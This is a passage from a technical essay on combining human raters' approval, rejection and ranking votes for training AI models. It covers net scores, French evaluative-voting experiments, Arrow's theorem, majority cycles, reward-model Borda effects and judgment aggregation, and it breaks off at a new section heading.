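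A common compromise between the two measures is to add k imaginary approvals and k imaginary rejections to every response before calculating its ratio. With k at 10, B still leads A by 65% to 60%. At 26 they tie, and for any higher k, A leads. As k grows, the ranking approaches that of the net score. So choosing between ratio and net score amounts to deciding how much evidence a response needs before a high ratio counts for much. (The net score also has a statistical justification if raters are equally reliable and make independent errors.)

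Under both measures, a response's score depends only on its own votes. If the raters' votes on two responses stay the same, adding or removing a third never changes the order of those two.

The third level of the ballot gives each rater more influence. Suppose X leads Y by one point and a new rater likes only Y. If raters can only approve or not, the new vote produces a tie, but if they can also reject, the new rater can approve Y and reject X, which moves the gap by two points and makes Y the sole winner. This violates a condition that Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, call "no single voter overrides", which requires that one additional voter never replace all the previous winners.

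They prove that any rule that satisfies this condition and consistency, and treats all voters and candidates equally, in effect reduces each ballot to a list of endorsed candidates and counts the endorsements. So a developer who wants rejections to count separately must give up one of these conditions. In a pool of 100 raters this seems a small loss, because a single rater can change the result only when the leading responses are almost tied.

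### A neutral response against a divisive one

Compensation is the most debatable of Alcantud and Laruelle's conditions. It treats a response that 50 raters approve and 50 reject as equal to one that leaves all 100 indifferent. A developer might prefer the second because it offends nobody, or the first because half the raters like it.

Gonzalez, Laruelle and Solal (2019), in *Dilemma with approval and disapproval votes*, show that this comparison decides much more than it seems to. They study a large family of rules that satisfy neutrality and three other conditions:

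- Raters can swap their votes on one response, while keeping their votes on the others, without changing the result. Only the totals for each response therefore matter.
- Removing a response changes nothing if some other response received an equal or higher vote from every rater and a higher vote from at least one.
- Removing raters who cast the same vote on every response changes nothing.

Because only totals matter under these conditions, a developer can simplify any profile by lining up the raters and assigning each response's approvals to those at the front and its rejections to those at the back. A response with fewer approvals and more rejections than another then gets an equal or lower vote from every rater, so it is eliminated. In the running example, all three responses remain because C has the most approvals but also the most rejections, B has the fewest of both, and A is in between.

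The first 12 raters in the line now approve all three responses, and the last 2 reject all three. Removing these 14 leaves the following votes:

| Response | Approvals | Rejections | Neutral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 28 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| C | 40 | 44 | 2 |

B now has only neutral votes, while A and C have both supporters and opponents. Every profile either reduces to a choice of this kind or has an obvious result. Once a developer has a policy for such choices, only one rule in the family remains. Gonzalez and colleagues examine four policies:

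| Policy for a response with only neutral votes | Resulting rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| It beats every divisive response | Fewest rejections, then most approvals | B |
| It drops out | Most approvals, then fewest rejections | C |
| It ties with the best divisive responses | Every response that no other beats on both counts | A, B and C tie |
| It loses only to responses with more approvals than rejections | Highest net score | A |

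The contest between A and C shows how much these policies differ. Once B is gone, 38 of the remaining 86 raters approve both responses and 28 reject both. The other 20 are all neutral about A, while 2 of them approve C, 16 reject it and 2 are neutral. A wins under the net score because C has more opponents than supporters, but C wins under the policy of dropping neutral responses, even though 16 of these raters reject it.

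A rule based mainly on rejections has the opposite fault, ranking a response that left everybody indifferent above one with 99 approvals and a single rejection. A model trained on its results would probably become inoffensive and bland. *Neutral candidates in approval and disapproval vote*, an earlier working paper by González, Laruelle and Solal (2017), characterised the first three rules in the table but not the net score. The later result makes the net score easier to compare with the other rules, because they differ only in how they resolve this one dilemma.

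The approval ratio is not in the family. In the lined-up profile, B wins on ratio with 86%. Removing the 14 raters who treated all responses alike leaves B with no verdicts, and A wins with 58%. This is a serious weakness if the developer only wants to know which response is best, since a rater who approves everything provides no information about that. But that rater's approvals are relevant if the developer also wants to know whether the responses are any good.

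Another option is the median, which ignores the distance between votes. *Majority judgment* picks the response with the best median grade, taking the lower of the two middle votes when the number of raters is even. C would win the running example, because 52 of 100 raters approve it, while the median votes for A and B are neutral. *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting* cites a proof by Balinski and Laraki (2022) that, with three grades, majority judgment never gives a voter a reason not to vote, whereas a quorum can, as the earlier example showed. However, the median is not very informative when feedback is sparse. Any response on which more than half the raters are neutral has a median of 0, so the tie-breaking rule would decide most comparisons.

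### Two scales that draw different votes

All these results take the ballots as given. But people can vote differently on a scale of −1 to 1 than on a scale of 0 to 2, even though both scales always produce the same winner if the votes are the same. French election experiments measured how much this matters.

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at five polling stations during the 2012 presidential election. Of the 4,319 voters invited, 2,340 agreed to take part. Each filled in an approval ballot and rated the ten candidates on a numerical scale, which ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. The researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote, since the towns differed politically.

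With one point added to every grade from Louvigny to make the scales comparable, the average grade was 0.82 there and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. Part of this gap arose because a blank counted as 0 in both towns, which was the middle grade in Louvigny but the lowest in Saint-Étienne. Blanks cannot explain all of it, because six of the ten candidates also received a significantly larger share of top grades in Louvigny, where the scale included a negative number, and a voter had to tick a box to give the top grade.

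Voters' thresholds for approval also differed. In Louvigny, 73% of voters gave the top grade to every candidate they had approved on the other ballot. In Saint-Étienne, 53% gave at least one approved candidate the middle grade and no approved candidate the lowest. When 1 was the only positive number, voters apparently saw it as the only way to express support.

François Hollande came first on both scales, but the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen fell from fifth place to eighth on the scale with a negative grade. Her average hardly changed, but three less prominent candidates overtook her because their averages rose, although she received the top grade more often than any of them. Baujard and colleagues calculated that the top grade in Louvigny would have to be worth at least 7.5, instead of 1, for her to pass all the less prominent candidates again.

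The length of the scale mattered much less. When the researchers merged the grades from 0 to 20 into three equal bands, 60% fell in the lowest band, 23% in the middle and 17% in the highest, nearly the same shares as on the scale from 0 to 2. But 9% of voters who used the long scale rated a candidate they had rejected on their approval ballot above one they had approved, compared with under 4% on the short scales. A longer scale seems to add some errors without changing the overall pattern.

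The comparison between towns and the treatment of blanks both leave the effect of negative numbers uncertain. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, removed both problems in an experiment during the 2017 presidential election. At two polling stations in Strasbourg, they randomly assigned 1,016 participants to one of four scales. A blank always counted as the lowest grade, and the ballot told voters so. There were 247 ballots on the −1 to 1 scale and 251 on the 0 to 2 scale. The table shows average grades for seven of the eleven candidates, again with one point added to those on the −1 to 1 scale.

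| Candidate | Scale 0 to 2 | Scale −1 to 1, plus one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (major) | 1.22 | 1.21 | −0.01 |
| Benoît Hamon (major) | 1.09 | 1.28 | +0.19 |
| Emmanuel Macron (major) | 1.01 | 1.11 | +0.10 |
| Marine Le Pen (major) | 0.15 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan (minor) | 0.27 | 0.52 | +0.25 |
| François Asselineau (minor) | 0.20 | 0.36 | +0.16 |
| Jacques Cheminade (minor) | 0.14 | 0.37 | +0.23 |

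All six minor candidates scored significantly higher on the negative scale, by between 0.14 and 0.25 points. Among the five major candidates, only Hamon's rise was significant at the 5% level. The results were similar for the other two scales, which had four levels each (−1 to 2 and 0 to 3). Five of the six minor candidates, along with Hamon and Mélenchon, did significantly better when the lowest grade was negative.

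Hamon also overtook Mélenchon for first place on the scale from −1 to 1. That change could easily be due to chance, since the gap was only 0.07 points and Mélenchon led on both four-level scales. The minor candidates' gains are much more convincing because they appeared regularly.

Baujard and colleagues attribute the effect to the symbolic force of a negative number. Voters who did not support a little-known candidate were willing to give them 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, but many hesitated to give them −1 when that was the lowest grade, and chose 0 instead. Voters who opposed Le Pen gave her the lowest grade whatever its label.

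If raters behave in the same way, negative labels will help unfamiliar responses such as B more than widely known and disliked ones. In a pool of 100, a rise of 0.14 to 0.25 points per voter would add 14 to 25 points to a response's net score, and A leads B by only 10. The effect might be smaller for chatbot answers than for presidential candidates. A developer can test this by randomly assigning raters to the two scales, as the researchers did in Strasbourg, and comparing the rankings before choosing one.

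## Which collective rankings are possible under which restrictions on preferences

If the numbers on a scale change how people vote, a developer might ignore the numbers and keep only each rater's ranking of the responses. A vote of +1 on A and 0 on B is then treated the same as a vote of 0 on A and −1 on B, because both rank A above B. Pairwise comparison data already has this form, because it shows which response a rater prefers but not by how much. With rankings alone, it may be impossible to combine votes fairly, depending on which rankings the raters have.

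### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that some reasonable conditions on a collective ranking contradict one another. As Ju (2010), in *Collective Choice for Simple Preferences*, states the theorem, no aggregation rule for three or more responses satisfies all five of these:

- **Unrestricted domain.** Raters may rank the responses in any way, with or without ties.
- **Transitivity.** If the collective result places A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it places A at least as high as C.
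- **Unanimity.** If every rater prefers A to B, the result places A above B.
- **Arrow's independence.** The collective order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single rater whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow's independence is stricter than the ordinary independence condition used so far, because the ordinary condition also lets the result on A and B depend on the size of their votes.

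*Majority comparison* places A above B if more raters prefer A to B than prefer B to A. It can violate transitivity by producing a majority cycle, but it satisfies every other condition.

A developer could require transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties. Ju reports that the remaining conditions then lead to an oligarchy, a fixed group that decides the ranking when its members agree and in which each member has a veto. One such rule places A above B only if somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B. With 100 raters, this rule would leave nearly every pair tied.

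The more promising escape is a domain restriction. Arrow's theorem assumes that raters may have any ranking at all, and real raters may not.

### Two levels of preference

If every rater either approves or rejects each response, each ballot has at most two levels, with the approved responses on top. A rater who approves everything or rejects everything is indifferent among the responses. Economists call preferences with at most two levels *dichotomous*.

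Ken-ichi Inada proved in 1964 that majority comparison is always transitive for such preferences. The raters who prefer A to B are those who approve A but not B. Adding the raters who approve both to each side doesn't change the gap, so

$$\text{raters preferring A} - \text{raters preferring B} = \text{approvals of A} - \text{approvals of B}$$

If A has 60 approvals and B has 45, A wins by 15, whether no rater approves both (60 to 45) or everyone who approves B also approves A (15 to 0). Majority comparison therefore ranks the responses by number of approvals, so the ranking can't contain a cycle.

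Other rules can break transitivity even here. Suppose A, B and C have 50, 44 and 38 approvals and the developer requires a margin of 10. A then ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C by 12. Ju shows that if a rule compares responses pair by pair and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity, it never produces a cycle of strict preferences on this domain. But only two such rules are fully transitive: majority comparison and the useless rule that ties everything. (This second result requires that raters can cast a sufficient variety of ballots.)

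In *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, Maniquet and Mongin (2015) proved that the approval ranking is the only rule for dichotomous preferences that returns a transitive ranking and satisfies anonymity, unanimity, Arrow's independence and the condition that two responses tie if every rater is indifferent between them.

Anonymity prevents one rater from dictating the ranking, unanimity prevents the rule from tying every response, and the condition on ties prevents a developer from giving some responses a head start. Arrow's independence excludes rules that split each rater's single vote equally among the responses they approve. Under such a rule, A would lose half a vote if a rater who had approved only A also approved C.

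This extends May's theorem about simple majority from two alternatives to any number, as long as each rater sorts them into two levels.

### Two levels in the result

Many training methods need the collective result to have two levels as well, with each response labelled good or bad. Maniquet and Mongin proved that if both the raters' preferences and the collective preference must be dichotomous, only a dictatorship satisfies unanimity and Arrow's independence. The dictator also decides all the ties, so the result copies one rater's ballot.

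Two raters are enough to show the difficulty of limiting the collective ranking to two levels. Rater 1 approves only A, rater 2 approves A and B, and neither approves C. Both prefer A to C, so A must be on the upper level and C on the lower one. Rater 1 prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C, while rater 2 prefers B to C but is indifferent between A and B. A rule that treats raters and responses equally must therefore decide both comparisons in the same way. It can't tie both, because A would then tie with C, so it must place A above B and B above C, which takes three levels.

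A dictatorship avoids the problem by following only one rater. If rater 1 decides, B joins C, and if rater 2 decides, B joins A. The full theorem also excludes every rule between equal treatment and dictatorship, such as rules that give some raters more weight than others.

Developers can get a two-level ranking without a dictator by accepting every response that reaches a quota of approvals, but this rule violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose the quota is 40 in a pool of 100 raters, where 30 approve A but not B, 20 approve B but not A, and the other 50 treat the two alike. If 15 of those 50 approve both, A passes with 45 approvals and B fails with 35. If none of the 50 approve either, both responses fail and rank equally, even though no rater's preference between A and B has changed.

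Accepting only the responses with the most approvals also violates the condition. If one rater approves only A and another approves only C, the rule accepts A and C and rejects B. If the first rater then approves C too, the rule accepts only C, so A is now rejected like B, although both raters still compare A and B as before.

For a quota, this loss is small if raters approve the responses they consider good enough. The result for each response still depends only on the votes for that response, so ordinary independence holds. The loss is more serious if raters approve whatever is better than the other responses on the screen, because the number of approvals then depends partly on which other responses are shown, and comparing it with a fixed quota makes little sense.

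Raters who use a form with two buttons may still have more than two levels of preference. Maniquet and Mongin warn that someone may choose a group of candidates without being indifferent among them. If all 100 raters approve both A and B, the two tie on approvals, even if 90 of the raters would pick A over B.

### Three levels and a majority cycle

With neutral votes, ballots have up to three levels, and three raters can produce a majority cycle:

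| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | + | 0 | − |
| Rater 2 | − | + | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | − | + |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever response the developer chooses, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative to it.

The 27 possible ballots on three responses produce all 13 possible rankings: six without ties, six with one tie, and one that ties everything. The domain is therefore unrestricted, so Arrow's theorem applies directly, and no method of combining the rankings can satisfy all of its conditions.

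A three-level ballot can't rank four responses A, B, C and D without a tie, so it restricts the preferences raters can express. But raters can still rank any three responses in any way. Maniquet and Mongin call this the *free triple property* and describe it as the main condition from which results like Arrow's follow. By Arrow's theorem, some rater dictates the ranking of A, B and C, and some rater dictates the ranking of B, C and D. They must be the same rater, because two different dictators could disagree about B and C. Linking triples in this way gives one dictator for all the responses. Two-level ballots lack the property because a rater can't use them to rank A above B and B above C.

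Arrow's theorem does not apply to net scores because they use the grades. In the cycle above, every response has one approval, one rejection and one neutral vote, so all three tie at 0.

Ranking responses by net score again gives up Arrow's independence condition. Suppose three raters vote + on A and 0 on B, and two vote − on A and + on B. B wins by a net score of 2 to 1, although most raters prefer A. If the first three lower their votes on B to −, B's score falls to −1 and A wins, even though each rater still prefers the same response as before.

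Ordinary independence holds, since the order of A and B depends only on the votes on A and B. Whether this is an acceptable escape depends on whether the grades have a meaning independent of the other responses shown. If raters lower their vote on B because an excellent response D appeared beside it, adding D can reverse the order of A and B. The French experiments also suggest that a vote of 0 depends partly on how the form labels it.

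The same problem can arise in the running example, with 100 raters and exactly the same totals as before. Here is one profile that fits them:

| Number of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | + | + | + |
| 20 | + | 0 | + |
| 18 | + | 0 | − |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 2 | − | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | − | 0 | − |
| 2 | − | − | − |

In this profile, A beats B by 38 to 28, B beats C by 44 to 40, and C beats A by 22 to 18. In the lined-up profile from the previous section, which has the same totals, A beats B and C, and B beats C. A developer who stores only the totals can't tell whether there is a cycle.

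### A cycle from missing votes

Missing votes can create a cycle even if every rater has only two levels of preference. Suppose each of three raters sees only two responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | + | − | missing |
| Rater 2 | missing | + | − |
| Rater 3 | − | missing | + |

Three raters each judge two of three responses. Rater 1 prefers A to B, rater 2 prefers B to C, and rater 3 prefers C to A. Majority comparison then gives a cycle in which each response beats one other by one vote to nil.

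By Inada's theorem, this cycle would disappear if the raters filled in the missing votes with any combination of approvals and rejections. For example, if all three were approvals, the responses would tie with two approvals each.

Treating the gaps as neutral votes reverses the original cycle. Rater 1 now appears to prefer A to C and C to B, rater 2 B to A and A to C, and rater 3 C to B and B to A. Majorities therefore prefer A to C, C to B and B to A. The direction of each majority preference depends on how the missing votes are encoded.

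Adding more raters wouldn't help if they repeated the same pattern. If 100 people replaced each rater, every response would win one comparison by 100 to 0. It would be better to let each rater judge all the responses to a prompt, or to assign pairs to raters at random. With random assignment, the people who judge A and B are a fair sample of all the raters, so in a large enough pool their majority will match the order of total approvals, unless the totals are very close.

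### Rankings with a shared structure

Raters can use many levels without creating cycles if their disagreements follow certain patterns, the best known of which is *single-peakedness*. Suppose all raters agree that A is the gentlest response, C the bluntest and B in between. Each rater has a favourite degree of bluntness and likes a response less the further it is from that favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparison is then transitive if the number of raters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median rater, who has at most half of the others on either side.

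The three-level cycle is not single-peaked on any axis. If it were, no rater would rank the middle response last. But rater 1 ranks C last, rater 2 ranks A last and rater 3 ranks B last, so none of the three responses can be in the middle.

Another pattern is *group separability*. Every set of three or more responses can be split into two groups so that each rater prefers everything in one group to everything in the other, though raters may disagree about which group is better. For example, suppose response A refuses a request while B and C comply. If every rater cares first about whether the model complies, each ranks A either first or last. Inada proved that majority comparison is transitive under this restriction too if the number of raters is odd.

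The odd number matters. In an example by Inada that Ju reproduces, four raters prefer A to B and B to C, while four others put B and C level and above A. B beats C by four votes to nil, but A ties with both. (Ju also notes that Sakai and Shimoji, in a 2006 paper on "dichotomous" preferences, studied a pattern close to group separability. The word there does not mean two levels of preference.)

Amartya Sen's 1966 *value restriction* covers both patterns. It requires every set of three responses to include one that no rater ranks best, one that no rater ranks in the middle, or one that no rater ranks worst. If rankings have no ties and the number of raters is odd, this rules out cycles.

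To see why, suppose majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Each majority contains more than half of all raters, so at least one rater belongs to both and ranks the responses A, B, C. If a majority also prefers C to A, then by the same argument another rater ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each response is then first in one of these rankings, second in another and third in the remaining one, which violates value restriction.

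This argument breaks down if raters are indifferent. In the running example, A can beat B with only 38 of 100 raters on its side, and two groups of that size need not overlap. Nine raters can produce a cycle on the bluntness axis even though none of them likes the middle response less than both extremes:

| Number of raters | A (gentle) | B (balanced) | C (blunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | + | − | − |
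| 3 | − | + | 0 |
| 2 | − | − | + |

A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Black's theorem does not apply because the four people who favor A are indifferent between B and C, and the two who favor C are indifferent between A and B.

Three-level ballots make such ties almost unavoidable. A rater who prefers the gentlest of four responses has only three possible votes (+, 0 and −), so at least two responses must get the same vote. A developer who wants to rely on single-peakedness should therefore ask for rankings or use a longer scale.

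These patterns are sufficient to prevent cycles, but not necessary. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for these patterns in AI benchmarks. The "voters" were metrics such as accuracy and speed, each of which ranked language models. With three accuracy metrics as voters, the rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in only 40% of cases, but majority comparison was transitive in 81%.

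Among 80 datasets from another collection, only four met any of the sufficient conditions that Gordienko and colleagues tested, yet 40 produced a transitive ranking. In 21 more, the full ranking was not transitive, but one model still beat all the others. The voters were metrics, not people, so these proportions don't carry over to human raters. But the results are a good reason to check for majority cycles directly, even if the raters' preferences meet none of these conditions.

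### Mixtures of responses

Because a language model can choose between responses at random, there is another escape from Arrow's theorem.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, let raters compare lotteries over the options and do not require preferences over these lotteries to be transitive. They assume that a rater comparing two lotteries prefers the one more likely to yield the better option. Raters may rank the options themselves in any way.

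In this setting, exactly one anonymous rule satisfies unanimity (in a slightly stronger form) and Arrow's independence. It compares lotteries by their average majority margin. It ranks lottery p above lottery q if a randomly chosen rater is more likely to prefer an option drawn from p to one drawn from q than the reverse. Collective preferences over lotteries can still be cyclic, but there is always at least one lottery that no other beats.

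In the 100-rater cycle, A beats B by 10 votes, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 4. For a cycle of three, the best lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A and B get 22% each and C gets 56%. C has the lowest net score but gets the highest probability because B, the only response that beats it, loses heavily to A.

The assumption about raters is strong. It requires a rater who ranks response A above B and B above C to prefer a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C to getting B for certain. Few people would prefer that gamble if C contained dangerous medical advice and B were merely dull.

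The usual alternative in economics is to assume that people maximise expected utility, so a very bad outcome can outweigh a more likely good one. Brandl and Brandt show that anonymous aggregation under Arrow's conditions is then possible only for dichotomous preferences, and only by approval voting. So if the developer thinks raters care how bad a bad response is, allowing lotteries does not make three-level rankings easier to combine.

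### How likely cycles are

A reward model can't represent a majority cycle, because a ranking by scores is always transitive. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there is no such cycle and no pair is tied, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair.

They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, three raters each choose a ranking at random. With three responses, 12 of the 216 possible profiles are cyclic, or about 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three, each with the same independent chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. For 300 responses it is at least 99.7%. The true figures are higher because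 this calculation ignores the other sets of three.

Liu and colleagues prove such a result for three or more raters. It also holds if some responses are more popular than others. In that version, each rater draws a first choice with probabilities proportional to fixed weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows.

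A response that beats every other response by majority also becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses about halves it. With large panels, the probability is almost inversely proportional to the number of responses.

These theorems are about random rankings and do not measure rater data. Real raters share many standards, which makes cycles rarer. In the benchmarks Gordienko and colleagues studied, majority comparison was transitive in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings of the same size.

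The theorem also keeps the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows without limit, whereas a typical prompt in a training set has only a few responses. It counts a cycle among any responses, even three bad ones that no developer would want to reward, although a cycle among the best responses matters much more.

### When reward training respects majorities

Even if there is no cycle, the usual training method may not follow the majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite an earlier result that fitting Bradley-Terry scores ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the sum of the shares of raters who prefer a response to each alternative. (This assumes that each pair gets the same number of labels.)

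Suppose three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority of 3 to 2 prefers A to each alternative. But the reward model gives B the highest score, because B's Borda count is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and A's is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B's count is higher because all five raters prefer B to C.

Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one rater labels each pair of responses, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest Borda count, and if the labels form a transitive ranking, the counts reproduce it. Each pair then has a winner with 100% of the votes, so a response's Borda count is its number of wins. The proof applies to strict preferences and requires a label for every pair, but different raters can label different pairs. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers usually collect one label per pair because a second would double the cost, and that this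 helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

That explanation goes too far if the aim is to follow the majority of a population. When one person labels a pair, the "majority" is that person. In the five-rater example, suppose the developer picks a rater at random for each pair:

- With a probability of 36%, A wins both its comparisons and gets the highest score.
- With a probability of 40%, B wins both its comparisons and gets the highest score.
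- With a probability of 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score.

When the labels are consistent, the reward model fits them perfectly, but it still favours B more often than A, the majority's choice. It can also encounter a cycle that doesn't exist in the population, similar to the one caused by missing votes.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair should replace them with a single majority label before training. The reward model then ranks responses by the number of majority comparisons they win, which is called the *Copeland rule*. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. If every rater ranks every response, this method always gives the highest score to a response that beats all the others. However, it treats a majority of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1.

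The choice between the Borda count and majority comparison matters less if raters have only two levels of preference. Suppose raters who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random. The expected share for A against B is then 50% plus half the difference between A's and B's approval shares, so the expected Borda count and majority comparison both rank responses by number of approvals. Whether standard training and majority rule agree therefore depends partly on how many levels of preference raters have, which the developer can check.

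### Testing the restrictions

| Restriction | Possible outcome | How to test it in data |
|---|---|---|
| None, or three levels on every triple | Only dictatorship satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions; net scores work if grades have a fixed meaning | Check whether raters use all three grades, and whether votes on A and B change when a third response appears beside them |
| Two levels, with every vote present | Majority comparison is transitive and ranks by approvals | Ask raters to choose between two responses they both approved or both rejected, with an option for "no preference" |
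| Two levels for raters and for the result | Only dictatorship satisfies unanimity and Arrow's independence; a quota gives up the latter | Check whether raters approve responses for being good enough or for being better than the others shown |
| Two levels, with missing votes | Cycles are possible | Count how many raters judged each pair, then repeat the comparison using only raters who judged every response |
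| Single-peaked rankings and an odd number of raters | Majority comparison is transitive | Try every order of the responses as an axis, and check that each rater's preference falls with each step away from the favourite |
| Group-separable rankings and an odd number of raters | Majority comparison is transitive | In every set of responses, look for a group that each rater places entirely above or entirely below the rest |
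| Value restriction, no ties and an odd number of raters | Majority comparison is transitive | For every three responses, record which ones raters place first, second and third, and look for an empty position |
| Any rankings, with raters who judge lotteries by the chance of a better draw | One anonymous rule satisfies Arrow's conditions except transitivity, and a best lottery always exists | Ask raters to choose between a middling response for certain and a gamble on a good or a bad one |
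| One label for every pair, with no ties | Standard reward training reproduces any transitive ranking in the labels, though not necessarily the population's | Count the labels per pair, then collect more on a sample of pairs to see how often the single label matches the majority |

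## Labels that depend on one another

In a majority cycle, each of the three collective answers is reasonable, but no ranking can contain them all. The same problem can arise with a single response if raters fill in several labels and the answer to one limits the answers to the others.

Suppose a form asks whether a response is helpful, whether it is safe and whether it is acceptable. The instructions define an acceptable response as one that is both helpful and safe. For now, every rater answers every question.

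### A majority that contradicts itself

| | Helpful | Safe | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three raters follow the definition, but the majority result violates it. A developer who trains on the first two labels will reward this response, and one who trains on the third will penalise it.

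Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts. *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) uses the standard example, in which three judges decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is therefore liable. The majority answer can be yes to each of the first two questions and no to the third.

Large pools have the same problem. If 70% of raters find a response helpful, 70% find it safe and the two opinions are statistically independent, only 49% find it both helpful and safe, and therefore acceptable. Separate majority votes would then label the response helpful, safe and unacceptable.

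### Why only vetoes survive

Three yes/no labels have eight combinations of answers, and the definition allows four of them: all yes, all no, only helpful, and only safe. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, call these the *feasible evaluations*. They studied rules that satisfy unanimity and label-by-label independence, and that always return a feasible evaluation when every rater submits one.

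For the three-label form, the only such rules give each member of a fixed group of raters a veto. A label gets a yes if every member of the group says yes, and otherwise a no. The proof uses the idea of a *decisive* group. A group of raters is decisive for a label if the label gets a yes whenever the group's members say yes and everyone else says no.

1. Suppose all raters call a response safe. By unanimity the result is safe too, so the collective answers on "helpful" and "acceptable" must match. Each rater's own answers on these two labels also match. A group that is decisive for one is therefore decisive for the other, and by the same argument for "safe".
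2. Take two decisive groups. Let the first group call the response helpful and the second call it safe, so that only raters in both groups call it acceptable. The result is helpful and safe, so it must be acceptable. The overlap of the two groups is therefore decisive.
3. A decisive group stays decisive if more raters join it. Let the larger group say "helpful" and the original group say "safe". Only the original group then says "acceptable", which is enough for a yes on that label. The result must therefore also be helpful, so the larger group is decisive.
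4. By step 2, the overlap of all the decisive groups is itself decisive. It has at least one member, because by unanimity a label gets a no if nobody says yes. This smallest group holds the veto.

If the developer also wants anonymity, the group must include everyone, and a single no among 100 raters overrules 99 yeses.

Nehring and Puppe studied other definitions of the final label, assuming that an extra yes never makes a label lose approval. If the final label depends on every criterion, vetoes remain possible only if exactly one combination of the criteria makes it true, or exactly one makes it false. "Helpful and safe" meets this condition because only one combination makes it true. "Helpful or safe" also meets it, but there the group's members have the reverse power, since a single yes from any of them is enough to approve a label.

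With more complicated definitions, dictatorship is the only aggregation rule left. One example is "helpful, and either harmless or accompanied by a warning", which is true for three of the eight combinations. Another is "meets at least two of these three criteria", which is true for four of the eight.

### When one rater decides everything

A fourth label can have the same effect. Suppose the form also has a label for whether a response is worth revising, defined as helpful or safe or both. "Acceptable" requires a rule under which "helpful" needs a yes from every member of some group, while under the rule required by "worth revising", one yes from any member of some group is enough. Both rules can hold for "helpful" only if the group has one member, who then decides all four labels.

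Dokow and Holzman proved exactly when this happens. Independence and unanimity force dictatorship if and only if the set of feasible evaluations meets two conditions. (They assume that each label can receive either answer.)

A set of labels meets the first condition, *total blockedness*, if chains of deductions lead from every answer to every other. One answer leads to another in a single step if the first, together with some fixed answers to other labels, forces the second. For example, if a response is not acceptable, then "helpful" leads to "not safe". The three-label form is not totally blocked, because a no leads only to other noes. Adding the label "worth revising" makes it totally blocked, because a no can then lead to a yes. If a response is worth revising, "not helpful" leads to "safe".

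The second condition is that the restrictions do more than require certain labels to have an odd or even number of yeses. Suppose the third label asks whether the first two have the same answer. Every feasible evaluation then has an odd number of yeses, which allows a strange rule that gives a label a yes if an odd number of raters say yes. With three raters, a label gets a yes if one rater says yes but a no if two do. Dokow and Holzman call this escape "narrow and unattractive", and a developer can exclude it by requiring monotonicity.

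The proof of dictatorship has three stages:

- **Power spreads along deductions.** If one answer leads to another, any group that can impose the first can impose the second. Otherwise the group's opponents could win on the second answer and produce an infeasible result. When chains connect all the answers, the same groups are decisive for all of them.
- **Decisive groups can be split.** Divide a decisive group in two. Let one part call a response safe but not helpful, let the other call it helpful but not safe, and let everyone outside the group call it both. The whole group imposes "not acceptable", so the result can't be both helpful and safe. One part must therefore have imposed its "not helpful" or "not safe", which makes that part decisive. Starting from 100 raters, at most seven halvings lead to a single decisive rater.
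- **Extra support does no harm.** The second condition guarantees that a decisive group stays decisive when others join it, so the single rater's answer always prevails.

Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is a special case, in which the labels are "A beats B", "B beats C" and "A beats C".

Giving up unanimity would not help much. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends these results to rules that violate it, and formalises the main ones in the proof-checking language Lean. Without unanimity, a developer could answer no to "helpful" and "acceptable" for every response and let the majority decide "safe". The labels would always be consistent, but useless for training.

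### What abstentions change

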